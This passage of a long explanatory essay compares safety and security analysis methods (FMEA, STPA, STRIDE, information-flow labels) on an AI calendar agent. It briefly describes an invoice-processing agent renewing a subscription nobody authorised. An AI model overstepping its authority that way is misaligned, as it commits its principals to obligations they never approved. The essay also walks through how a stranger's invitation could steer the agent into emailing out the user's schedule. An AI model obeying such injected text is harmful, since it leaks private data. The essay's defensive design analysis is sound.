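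Another of their examples is less clear-cut. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface. The software met its requirements, but an analyst going through the blocks might still have found the problem by asking what would happen if a leg sensor gave a signal at the wrong time. The rental car's problem would have been harder to find this way, because the ferry would not have been on a diagram of the car.

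Leveson argues that FMEA and similar methods take a system apart, study the pieces separately and combine the results. This works if the pieces behave the same alone as together and there are no feedback loops between them. She accepts that these assumptions were close enough to the truth for older electromechanical equipment, but thinks they don't hold for systems full of software and people.

Her alternative theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands to something and gets feedback about the result. It chooses commands using a model of the current situation, and an error in that model can lead to a dangerous command. Broken parts are still a cause of accidents in STAMP, but only one of several kinds.

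A part can break because its operator is missing feedback. At the University of Graz, the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator didn't reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Someone who examined only the pedals might have ordered stronger ones without finding this cause.

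### Four steps, and four ways to go wrong

An STPA analysis goes like this:

1. Agree on the losses to prevent and list the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard has to describe the whole system ("two aircraft are too close together") and not a part ("the brakes have failed"). Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten. Each hazard, turned around, gives a constraint, such as a minimum distance between aircraft.
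2. Draw the control structure, a diagram that places controllers above the things they control. Downward arrows are commands and upward arrows are feedback.
3. Take each command and work out when it would lead to a hazard. Such a command is called an unsafe control action.
4. Write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

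In the third step, analysts consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

- The controller doesn't give it when safety requires it.
- The controller gives it when it causes a hazard.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or continues too long. This applies only to commands that last for some time, such as braking.

Leveson and Thomas say that these categories are provably complete, but the proof can cover only the kinds of unsafe command. The analyst still has to think of the circumstances that make a command unsafe. Every entry must state them, because nobody would deliberately design in a command that was always dangerous. An automatic brake command, for example, is useful after landing but may be disastrous during take-off. The take-off case goes in the table even if the pilots could probably override the command in time,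 because analysts at this stage assume the worst case and disregard safeguards.

### The calendar agent as a control problem

The losses are the same three as in the worksheet. Three hazards could lead to them:

- H1: A message about to go out contains information that its recipient shouldn't have.
- H2: The people due at a meeting have different times for it, or a time that one of them can't make.
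- H3: The agent is acting on instructions from someone other than the user.

The control structure is simpler than the block diagram, because most of the tools have become arrows.

```
                      user
     requests,        |  ^    questions,
     approvals        v  |    replies
             model and loop program
     update_event,    |  ^    events, tool results,
     send_email       v  |    saved notes
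             calendar and attendees
```

Drawing it reveals that the agent can email attendees but has no tool for reading their replies. If Bob writes back that he can't make the new time, the agent never receives his message. The block diagram had no arrow for replies either, but none of the worksheet's five prompts would make an analyst look for one.

The table below applies the third step to the two commands that change something outside the agent.

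| Command | Type | Circumstances that make it unsafe | Hazard | Also in the block worksheet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | Not given | A meeting has moved and an attendee doesn't know | H2 | Yes, under "no output" |
| `send_email` | Given | The text has details of an event that the recipient isn't attending | H1 | Yes, under the model and the confirmation step |
| `send_email` | Given | The address came from a stranger's invitation | H1, H3 | Yes, under the model |
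| `send_email` | Too early | The calendar edit that it announces hasn't gone through | H2 | Yes, under "wrong order" |
| `send_email` | Stopped too soon | Only some of the attendees have had their notice | H2 | No |
| `update_event` | Not given | The user has approved a move | H2 | Yes, under "no output" |
| `update_event` | Given | The new time suits the user but not Bob, whose calendar the agent can't see | H2 | No |
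| `update_event` | Too late | The user has filled the new slot since the agent proposed it | H2 | No, though the guide word "late" pointed to it |
| `update_event` | Continued too long | Bob has a scheduling agent too, and each agent keeps undoing the other's move | H2 | No |

Five of the nine entries are in the worksheet, or would be once someone filled in all 40 rows. Of the four new ones, the round of emails that stops partway is the least impressive, since adding a sixth prompt about duration to the worksheet would be enough to find it. The other three are the kind Leveson has in mind. The agent can choose a time that Bob can't make, or two agents can move a meeting back and forth all afternoon, without any block failing.

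The table also lacks much of what the worksheet has, such as the missing time zones, the weekly series that moves as a whole, and the email copied to an old thread. These appear in the fourth step as causes. Missing time zones are bad feedback, and the other two are commands that a tool carries out wrongly. All ten of the worksheet's sample rows fit somewhere. But the analyst has to think of them at that point, whereas anyone completing the worksheet has five rows about `update_event` to fill in.

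Here is the fourth step for the entry about private details, in which the email to Bob gives the medical appointment as the reason for the move. An analyst would look for explanations all the way round the control loop:

- The model lacks feedback that it needs. `list_events` returns the appointment's title like any other, and nothing in the context indicates that it is private or what Bob is allowed to know.
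- The standing instructions are incomplete. They tell the model to notify attendees but don't mention what to leave out, and polite emails about a change of plan usually give a reason.
- The user is a controller as well, and approves the move with a wrong picture of what will follow. The confirmation step showed the new time and not the email, so the user expects Bob to get a bare notice.
- No copy of the email comes back to the user, who therefore can't speak to Bob about it or stop the agent from doing the same thing next week.

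The scenario includes reasons missing from the worksheet's two rows on this email, and it adds the question of what the user sees afterwards. Because privacy is among the losses, there is also no need to argue over whether the model failed. But a careful block analysis also starts with losses, so that last point is an advantage only over careless ones.

### Whose losses count

The result depends heavily on the losses listed at the start. Doshi and colleagues, who devised the calendar agent, derive theirs from people's values. They identify everyone with a stake in the agent, including those who never use it, and ask what each of them values. Reversing each value gives a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The attendees value timely communication, so another is a delay in hearing about changes. Doshi and colleagues then look for behaviour that could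 cause each loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and arrive at two requirements:

1. Notification emails include only the essential details of an event (its time, location, title and description). They leave out private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user has explicitly authorised it.
2. Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies all the other attendees.

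A designer who thought only about the user could easily miss the second requirement. Without that requirement, an agent that never sent any email would count as safe.

Doshi and colleagues derive requirements from losses without a control diagram or a table of unsafe commands, and then turn the requirements into data-flow and ordering rules that software can enforce. The first requirement covers the private details in the table above, and the second covers missing and incomplete notices. Neither prevents the agent from choosing a time that Bob can't make or from competing with his agent over the same meeting, two entries that came from the steps Doshi and colleagues skipped.

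Two members of the same team had earlier searched much more widely for losses. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analysed an app that recommends hiking trails inside ChatGPT. With help from OpenAI's GPT-4o model, they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. The model could go through all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. The researchers say they wouldn't have anticipated some of the hazards, such as sending hikers to ecologically sensitive areas or out in dangerous conditions.

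They then designed controls for three of the 50 hazards, including a dashboard for monitoring the app. When they checked the dashboard for unsafe commands, they realised that nothing ensured anyone would look at it regularly, or keep looking after too many notifications. This is a good argument for analysing safeguards as well as the original system. But Hong and colleagues' position paper has one worked example and doesn't compare its list of hazards with what experienced analysts would have produced. Fifty hazards is also at least five times as many as Leveson and Thomas recommend, and "lack of personalization" is a much less serious loss than a leaked diagnosis.

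A wide view of the system can also reveal hazards that begin outside the software. Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, studied software at the Aerospace Corporation that searches managers' weekly reports for problems that might affect several customers. One hazard they identified was that managers might leave bad news out of their reports. Better language-processing models wouldn't help with that, so they proposed that the chief engineer's office give managers better guidance. Someone analyzing the software block by block would probably have taken the reports as given.

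### Separate programs on a shared computer

An agent's tools often come from suppliers who know nothing about one another. Aircraft makers created a similar situation when they adopted integrated modular avionics, in which functions that used to have their own computers share one. Different teams or companies write the programs. The platform separates the programs by giving each its own portion of memory and processor time, and documents specify the format of the data they exchange.

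In 2014, Fleming and Leveson, in *Improving Hazard Analysis and Certification of Integrated Modular Avionics*, argued that programs separated in this way can still interfere with one another through the data they share. Their example is a signal that the flaps are "extended". (Flaps are the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed.) The specified format allows at least four meanings:

- The flaps have reached their first extended position.
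- The flaps have left the retracted position.
- The pilot's lever has reached its first extended position.
- The pilot's lever has left the retracted position.

The differences matter because flaps may take five to ten seconds to reach their position, and after a hydraulic failure they may not follow the lever at all. The program that controls reverse thrust needs a signal as soon as the flaps start to come out, since the redirected air could damage them. The crew needs to know when the flaps are fully in position, because their task isn't finished until then. Whichever meaning the flap program uses, one of the two gets a misleading signal. The reverse-thrust program and the cockpit display exchange no data, so nobody looking at them would expect a conflict. And if the flap team switches to another meaning, the format stays the same, so the other teams may never find out.

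Something similar happened on a Boeing 747. During take-off, false signals indicated that the thrust reversers on two engines had unlocked, and the aircraft automatically retracted some of its leading-edge flaps for about 23 seconds, as it was designed to do when reversers really unlock. The crew got stall warnings without knowing why, but kept the aircraft flying. This isn't a pure case of harm without failure, because false signals started the sequence, but the danger came from the aircraft's correct response to them.

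For the calendar agent, the ambiguous word might be "confirmed". The calendar service could use it to mean that the organiser has fixed the time, while the model takes it to mean that everyone has accepted. Each block would handle the word correctly by its own definition.

Fleming and Leveson had to extend STPA to deal with such cases. They found that analysing one control loop at a time made links between loops difficult to see, and Leveson sees a similar weakness in analysing one block at a time. Their extra step is to list every piece of information that more than one controller uses and check that those controllers all interpret it the same way. A block analyst could do this just as well. Fleming and Leveson worked through their small example by hand, and acknowledge that this could be a serious limitation for larger systems.

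### What Google found

Google has applied STPA to ordinary software since 2020, hoping to prevent outages. Two engineers working part-time completed its pilot study in five months. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports Google's conclusion that the analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if engineers had done it at the outset. That is a good result for so little work, but Google was judging its own past, and it is easier to see how an analysis would have prevented an incident after it has happened.

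*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), an article for the computing association USENIX, describes an outage that illustrates what Google's engineers were looking for. A Google program reduces a service's share of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than its quota. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and calculated a new quota to match. The system waited several weeks before applying any cut so that someone could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone. The cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

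Google's engineers had focused on how the program calculated quotas much more than on where its usage figures came from. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that, in system after system, engineers understand the commands better than the feedback. Similarly, the calendar agent's designers would naturally test the emails it writes, but might never ask what information `list_events` omits. Falzone and Treynor Sloss also say that analyses taking a few engineer-weeks each have uncovered hundreds of scenarios that might have led to trouble.

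Google found another flaw before it caused an incident. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes how Google Maps gets road closures from an outside provider's list. A program compares each new list with the previous one and sends only the differences to the map. If 25th Street is on the list but the command to close it never takes effect, the program doesn't try again, because the next list also includes 25th Street and so shows no difference. Drivers still see the street as open. The analysis took 26 hours of engineers' time, whereas Klein and colleagues estimate that dealing with such a defect in production would take months.

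Their slides sum up the case with the words "No component failed", which seems too strong. Something lost the original command, and tracing forward from a worksheet row for "no output" at that point would lead to the same flaw. The control diagram does make the remedy easier to see. The program had no feedback about what the map actually showed, so the engineers could add that feedback.

### The price of a broader search

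STPA is harder to learn than a worksheet. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, tells beginners that they need training and practice with a qualified instructor. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, describes a two-day workshop where participants struggled to choose the right level of detail for a control diagram, and the instructors struggled to understand seven different software systems well enough to help. People enjoyed a later workshop that covered the whole method, but most of them never tried STPA on their own systems.

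STPA takes moderate effort with a facilitator. The slides *STPA for program management* (2025) describe an analysis of a programme for training staff in generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, some 50 hours of work altogether. The calendar worksheet would take one person about a day. For an agent that reschedules meetings, that difference may decide which method to use.

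Language models could narrow the gap. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) regard cost as the main obstacle to wider use of STPA, and they built a tool in which a language model does much of the writing. They also warn that such models cite safety standards that don't exist and write constraints too vague to test. Their tool therefore checks the finished analysis and withholds the final report if it finds errors, unless an engineer gives a written reason for releasing it. An organisation without a trained analyst would still struggle to judge whether that reason was sound.

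Knowing when to stop is also difficult. The third step has a natural end because there are only so many combinations of controller, command and type. Tetteh and colleagues' tool creates a slot for each combination, which the model must fill with an unsafe command or a reason why none applies. If the calendar agent's user has two commands (request and approve) and its model has four (its three tools and saving a note), the six commands and four types give 24 slots, fewer than the worksheet's 40 rows. But each slot may hold several entries, and the fourth step has no fixed set of slots. Leveson and Thomas, for example, put "Etc." at the end of their list of reasons why a brake controller might not register a landing.

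In STPA, every scenario traces back to a loss, so a team can rank the losses and start with the worst. The team could also stop following a chain of causes once it reaches one that somebody can fix. Neither rule shows that the list of scenarios is complete, and because STPA leaves out probabilities, a team with a hundred scenarios has little help in separating the common ones from the far-fetched.

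A control diagram can omit things just as a block diagram can. Leveson and Thomas note that it usually doesn't show physical relationships, such as which parts sit close together or how a fire would spread. External software libraries are also hard to place on it because they neither give commands nor return feedback, yet changes in them often break agents. Holthaus replies that a control diagram is at least small enough to think about. His example of a data-flow diagram has 33 boxes, while a typical control diagram at Google has 10 to 15. On one with only four, his colleagues immediately noticed that a controller lacked feedback it needed for its decisions. Missing feedback can be spotted this way because a command without it looks odd, but a missing controller, such as Bob's scheduling agent, leaves no visible gap in the diagram.

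Agents also make commands harder to distinguish from feedback. On the diagram, the events from `list_events` travel upwards as feedback, but they can include an instruction that a stranger typed into an invitation, which may work as a command. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts concerned with security to ask how an adversary could inject or alter each piece of feedback, so STPA can cover prompt injection. But the analyst has to remember to ask, because the label on the arrow shows what kind of information it carries, not who wrote it.

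## The case for following data across trust boundaries

Security engineers would first ask who wrote the text on that arrow, because they expect some authors to be hostile. An aircraft engineer can multiply the probabilities of two independent failures and may get a reassuringly small number, but that number shouldn't reassure anyone if somebody wants both failures and can cause them. An attacker picks the most damaging failure and can usually try again if the first attempt fails.

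For this reason, security engineers care more about what an outsider's data can reach and how private data could get out than about listing everything that might go wrong in each block.

### Six kinds of threat

They usually work from a data flow diagram. It looks much like a block diagram, but it distinguishes processes, which act on data, from data stores, which keep it, and from external entities such as users. In the calendar agent, the loop program, the model and the tools are processes, and the memory store is a data store. One trust boundary separates outsiders from the calendar service, and another separates `send_email` from the email recipients.

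Analysts then look for six types of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. Microsoft developed the method for ordinary software, but all six types apply to the calendar agent.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | An outsider sends an invitation in Bob's name |
| Tampering | Altering data without permission | Somebody changes the saved note about Bob's preferences |
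| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A sender denies having written an invitation, and no log exists |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | An email mentions the medical appointment |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | Hundreds of invitations fill the context |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | A stranger's text makes the agent send email as the user |

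Security engineers also disagree about whether to analyze a system block by block. In STRIDE per element, the analyst takes each element of the system diagram and checks a chart for the threat types that apply to it. In STRIDE per interaction, the analyst examines each exchange between two elements, such as a sensor sending a reading to a gateway.

In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) tested the two variants on 110 master's students with little background in security. Fourteen teams used the first variant and 13 used the second. Each team had about four hours to draw a data flow diagram of a home monitoring system and look for threats. The researchers compared each team's results with a list of correct threats they had drawn up for that team's diagram.

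*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the experiment with 45 students, mostly working in pairs. In the table below, precision is the share of reported threats that were correct, and recall is the share of existing threats that a team found.

| Measure | Tuma and Scandariato: per element | Per interaction | Mbaka and Tuma: per element | Per interaction |
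|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | About 0.6 | About 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.49 | Not measured | Not measured |

Only the difference in recall was statistically significant, and it favoured analysing the system by element. One possible reason is that the instructions for analysing it by interaction are more complicated. The interaction teams also drew slightly larger diagrams. In the replication, their lead in productivity came largely from one pair, which found ten correct threats in 55 minutes. Without that pair, their average would drop from 3.57 to about 2.8 an hour.

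For beginners, examining one element at a time seems at least as good. But Tuma and Scandariato also found that teams using either variant identified threats more reliably where data crossed a trust boundary, which supports the security engineers' choice of where to look first. The students' system had no component that might treat data as instructions, so the result may not apply to agents.

### From an invitation to an email

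Here is how STRIDE per interaction would deal with a stranger's invitation to the calendar agent's user:

1. The outsider sends the invitation to the calendar service. The main threat is spoofing, because the sender may use a colleague's name.
2. `list_events` returns the invitation with the day's other events, and the loop program copies them all into the context. This is a form of tampering, since a stranger has added to the material that the model works from.
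3. The loop program sends the context to the model. If the model obeys an instruction in the invitation, the stranger has gained the user's powers, which is elevation of privilege.
4. The model requests a call to `send_email`. The request looks the same as one that the user wanted.
5. `send_email` delivers the week's schedule to the stranger's address, which is information disclosure.

An analyst who looked only at the fifth interaction would see an email tool sending an email, and would have to go back to the first interaction to learn who chose the address. Looking at pairs of elements is therefore not quite enough, and some security engineers follow scenarios from end to end.

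In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared that approach, called eSTRIDE, with the element-by-element one. They observed 15 practitioners at two automotive organisations. At each one, two teams analysed the same system. Both methods produced the same number of threats in a given time, but eSTRIDE users found twice as many high-priority ones. With only four teams, differences in skill could explain much of that gap. eSTRIDE users also identify valuable assets first, which may matter as much as following scenarios.

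### Threat models of agents

Many recent threat models concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a data flow diagram of MCP but lists 57 threats component by component. It classes 22 as tampering, 16 as information disclosure and only one as repudiation. The students also found few repudiation threats, so perhaps people overlook them.

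Listing attacks by component separates related ones. Huang and colleagues' list puts hidden instructions under the model as prompt injection, under the server as poisoned schemas, and under data stores as poisoned tools and content. Some entries also fit STRIDE badly. Huang and colleagues classify blind trust in a model's output as tampering, although nobody has altered anything.

*MCPThreatHive* (2026) attributes such difficulties to STRIDE's focus on a system's logic, while these attacks target a model's reasoning. It still sorts threats by STRIDE's six types. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a category for threats specific to AI agents. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, put "Agent Goal Hijack" first in its top ten for agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes this as malicious content that changes an agent's objectives or decisions.

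NIST, the US standards agency, began collecting advice in January with its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Riggs, Hamin and colleagues summarized the replies in May in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (2026).

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) advises companies to trace the path from untrusted text to a consequential action, then identify an independent boundary that limits the effect. The guide also recommends modelling separate components first, because a broad system is harder to model at once. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided the team goes on to trace the paths.

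### One context, three ingredients

The path from the invitation to the email exists because the loop program puts everything into one context. The calendar agent's three tools and its memory store all return text to that context. A result from any of the four can influence a later call to any of them, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 possible flows. The block diagram has no separate arrow for any of these flows. An agent with 20 tools would have 400 possible flows among the tools alone.

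Few people would want to examine 400 flows individually. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a shortcut, which is to avoid giving one agent all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send information out

The calendar agent has all three as ordinary parts of its job: the user's events, strangers' invitations and `send_email`. A worksheet row about one block could still reveal the resulting attack, as the model's row did, but it wouldn't show that removing any one of the three would prevent the theft. Willison distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. He also warns that MCP encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers, so the dangerous combination may arise even after every supplier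 has checked its own product.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. It extends the third ingredient to include changing anything, as well as communicating. Within a session, an agent may have at most two of the three ingredients, unless a person or some other reliable check approves its actions. For example, a developer could make the calendar agent ignore invitations from strangers, or require approval for every edit and email. Hiding the details of events would be less effective, because a stranger's instruction could still move the user's meetings.

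The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, but it is coarse. It also applies to each session separately, but a memory store can carry a stranger's text from one session into the next.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information flow control is more precise because it tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system for agents built at Microsoft. FIDES gives each piece of data one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and another that lists the people who may read it.

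Labels combine by fixed rules. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. Suppose the model writes an email using details of the medical appointment, which only the user may read, and of the work meeting, which Bob may read too. The permitted readers of the email are:

{user} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user}

Bob isn't among them, so the program won't send it to him, whether or not there is an attacker. Nobody has to judge whether the appointment's title is sensitive.

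In an agent, the process goes like this:

1. A tool returns data, and the program labels it according to its source.
2. The program adds the data to the context, which takes on the combined labels of everything in it.
3. The model's next output gets the same labels, because it is hard to tell which parts of the context influenced it.
4. Before running a tool call, the program checks the labels against a policy. An action with real consequences may require a trusted context, and a message may require that every recipient is a permitted reader.
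5. If the call complies, the program runs it. If not, the program blocks it or asks the user.

In this simple form, the method would leave the calendar agent able to do almost nothing. After one call to `list_events`, the context would contain strangers' text and private appointments. The method would then treat the context as untrusted and readable only by the user, so the agent could no longer move a meeting or email anyone.

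FIDES avoids much of this by hiding data. When a tool result would make the context's labels more restrictive, the program stores the result and gives the main model only a placeholder. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool without seeing the contents. It can also ask a second model, which has no tools, a question about the contents and limit the answer to yes or no. A malicious invitation might still produce the wrong answer, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction.

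Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Without policy checks, a basic agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attacks. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks. This shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but the researchers had labelled as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, and a developer doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will choose.

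Even then, the guarantee covers only direct flows of data. If the agent moves Bob's meeting, Bob can infer that something more important came up, even if the email doesn't say so. FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Huang and colleagues consider malicious instructions in those descriptions the most serious client-side threat in MCP, and found that five of the seven MCP clients they tested didn't check for them before using a description.

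### Rules for the calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues use labels to prevent accidents as well as attacks. They turn the two requirements described earlier, about private details and prompt notices, into specifications that a program can check:

- Event details are private to anyone who isn't attending, and anything derived from them is at least as private. No `send_email` call may include data that is private to its recipient, although the user can explicitly change a privacy label.
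- The agent must follow each `update_event` call directly with one `send_email` call to every attendee.

The first rule covers data flow and the second covers the order of actions. A program outside the agent would intercept each tool call and enforce the specifications in four tiers.

| Tier | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the flow | Private data may not go into `send_email` |
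| Mustlist | Requires the flow | Every attendee gets an email after an update |
| Allowlist | Permits the flow without asking | The first notice to each attendee needs no confirmation that it is necessary |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

The tiers can conflict. A cautious developer might block all emails after a call to `list_events`, an option Doshi and colleagues mention. But the agent has to read the calendar to find a clash, so this rule would also block the notices that the second specification requires. Read strictly, the first specification would even prevent the agent from telling Bob the new time, because the agent chose that time to avoid a private appointment. The user would have to release the new time when approving the move.

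Analysts can look for such problems before anyone builds the agent. Doshi and colleagues described the tools, the labelled messages and the steps of a run in Alloy, a language based on formal logic. They defined a leak as private data reaching a tool that isn't authorised to have it. Alloy's analyser searched every possible run up to a fixed size. When the model left out the rules, the analyser quickly found runs in which private data went into an outside email. With the rules and confirmations in place, it found no violations, and it found that the agent could still do useful work, such as rescheduling an event and notifying the participants.

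A search like this covers sequences that no tester would think of, but only up to the chosen size, so it could miss a violation that takes more steps. It also assumes that the labels are correct, that the tools behave as described and that no call bypasses the checks. If the calendar service returned the wrong list of attendees, the agent could send private details to a stranger without breaking any rule. The worksheet's rows on the calendar service are a good place to look for that failure. The search didn't involve a real language model, and the researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules.

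### What the rules cost and what they miss

Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods of assigning these labels rely on expensive manual work or unreliable guesses. Much of the labeling is easy for a calendar, because the attendee list already shows who may read an event. For other tools, they propose that MCP require suppliers to declare what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. A tag of "unsure" could prompt a question to the user. A dishonest supplier would presumably declare its tool trustworthy, so companies might have to limit agents to certified tools or to suppliers they trust.

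Strict rules also make agents less useful. In tests by Costa and colleagues, policy checks cut the basic agent's completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on messaging tasks. Under the same kind of checks, FIDES, which hides data from the model, completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the messaging tasks. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger model, so the loss may be smaller with today's models.

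Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider this comparison unfair. An agent without such checks often has to ask a person before doing anything consequential, but the earlier tests assumed it could act freely. The researchers counted the human approvals agents needed on completed tasks. With the model o3-mini, a basic agent needed 48.2 on average across the benchmark. Adding labels reduced that to 32.4 without lowering the completion rate, and FIDES needed 18.8. The researchers then built an agent that considers the policies when it plans. It finished 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 24.3% for the basic agent.

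People should be more likely to read approval requests when there are fewer of them. The new agent can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document instead of approving each action that follows from it. One approval might then cover ten items on a to-do list, but it would also cover any malicious instruction the user overlooked.

The hardest objection to answer is that much harm involves neither an attacker nor a leak. Kolluri and colleagues accept that labels can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks, because labels don't stop a model from misunderstanding its task. Meta likewise excludes agents' mistakes from its rule. In the calendar agent, labels would stop the medical email, but not a needless move caused by missing time zones or two scheduling agents endlessly undoing each other's changes.

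In a similar example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it so that work can continue. The supplier and the amount are both within its limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to its assigned task and requiring separate approval for new commitments. A program can enforce both these restrictions and the ordering rule that Doshi and colleagues wrote for notices, but tracing untrusted data would not have suggested either.

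## What comparisons of the methods have found

A worked example like the calendar agent can show that a method is able to find a certain hazard, but not how often its users would find it. To learn that, researchers have to give the same system to analysts using different methods and compare the results. A few have done this with cars, trains and aircraft, but none studied an AI agent. Much of the evidence for STPA comes from people who developed or teach it.

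### Two analysts and one car

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, noted that STPA's developers had taken part in the earlier comparisons with methods like FMEA. Sulaman's team tried FMEA and STPA on a car's collision avoidance system, which uses radar and a camera to detect obstacles, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't respond.

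One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA for an earlier study. A second researcher did an FMEA from the same documents, without seeing the STPA results. Neither had a time limit, and they estimated afterwards that they had needed about the same time. The first researcher then matched the two lists, and the second checked the matches.

| Hazards | Number |
|---|---|
| Found with FMEA | 21 |
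| Found with STPA | 22 |
| Found with both | 13 |
| Found only with FMEA | 8 |
| Found only with STPA | 9 |
| All distinct hazards | 30 |

The totals are almost equal, but each analyst missed more than a quarter of the 30 hazards. Both probably missed others too. The FMEA found 13 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or 59%. If it found the same share of all the hazards in the system, there would be about 36. The true number is probably higher, because a hazard that is easy to find with one method tends to be easy to find with the other.

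Hazard counts also depend on how finely the hazards are divided. The researchers' detailed list shows 11 hazards under STPA alone, not nine. The numbers differ because two of the STPA entries each correspond to two FMEA entries, so 13 FMEA hazards match 11 STPA hazards.

Sulaman and colleagues also sorted the hazards by type, and some hazards belong to more than one. Their percentages for the hazards that only one method found correspond to these numbers:

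| Type | STPA only (11 hazards) | FMEA only (8 hazards) |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 |
| Software | 8 | 5 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 |

The first row fits Leveson's argument that examining parts separately hides the interactions between them, but the evidence in that row is only two hazards. The second row fits less well with claims that FMEA can't deal with software. Neither method found any human errors, perhaps because the driver has little to do in this system.

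The individual hazards are more informative than the types. Only the STPA analyst listed ways a false signal could make the car brake for no reason. Only the FMEA analyst noticed that the driver might be unable to switch from automatic to manual braking, and that an attacker might impersonate one of the car's sensors. FMEA found the attacker because the researchers' version of it included security among the possible causes of failure.

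The attack then received a low priority. In this kind of FMEA, the analyst rates severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ratings. The manual braking failure got 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, the highest score in the worksheet. The attack got 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, because the analyst put its probability at 0.01%. Sulaman and colleagues give this as an example of a misleading score.

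STPA gave better explanations of how hazards could arise. The causes it identified were more detailed and often included messages that arrived late or not at all. This detail matters to whoever has to fix the system, even if the number of hazards is the same.

Each method had only one analyst, so the study can't separate the effects of the methods from those of the analysts. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, while the STPA analyst had five years in research. The STPA analyst also treated sensor readings as if they were commands, asking for example what would happen if the object detection signal were missing. Leveson and Thomas would call that signal feedback and consider it later, when looking for causes. Treating every signal alike makes STPA more like a block-by-block search, which may partly explain why the results were so similar.

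### Twenty-one students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The students used FMEA, fault trees and STPA to analyse the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. They worked on paper so that the quality of the software tools wouldn't affect the results.

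The students' ratings of how easy the methods were to apply, understand and use did not differ significantly. The students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA but also needed more time, so some of STPA's lead might come from the extra time. An experiment that gave everyone the same number of hours would be a better guide for a team with a deadline.

The measure also favoured STPA because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted only requirements for software, which STPA was largely designed to deal with. Finding a worn motor in a train door, for example, would not have added to anyone's score. They also did not weight the requirements by importance, so a rule against opening the doors of a moving train would count the same as a minor one.

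A 2007 experiment described by Sulaman and colleagues suggests that the best method depends on where the failure occurs. It compared FMEA with misuse cases, which start from the ways somebody might use a system wrongly. Misuse cases were better for finding failures in interactions with users, and FMEA was better for finding failures inside the system. The calendar agent needs both kinds of search, because the medical email involves a confusing question to the user as well as a badly written message.

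### The wheel brakes, reworked twice

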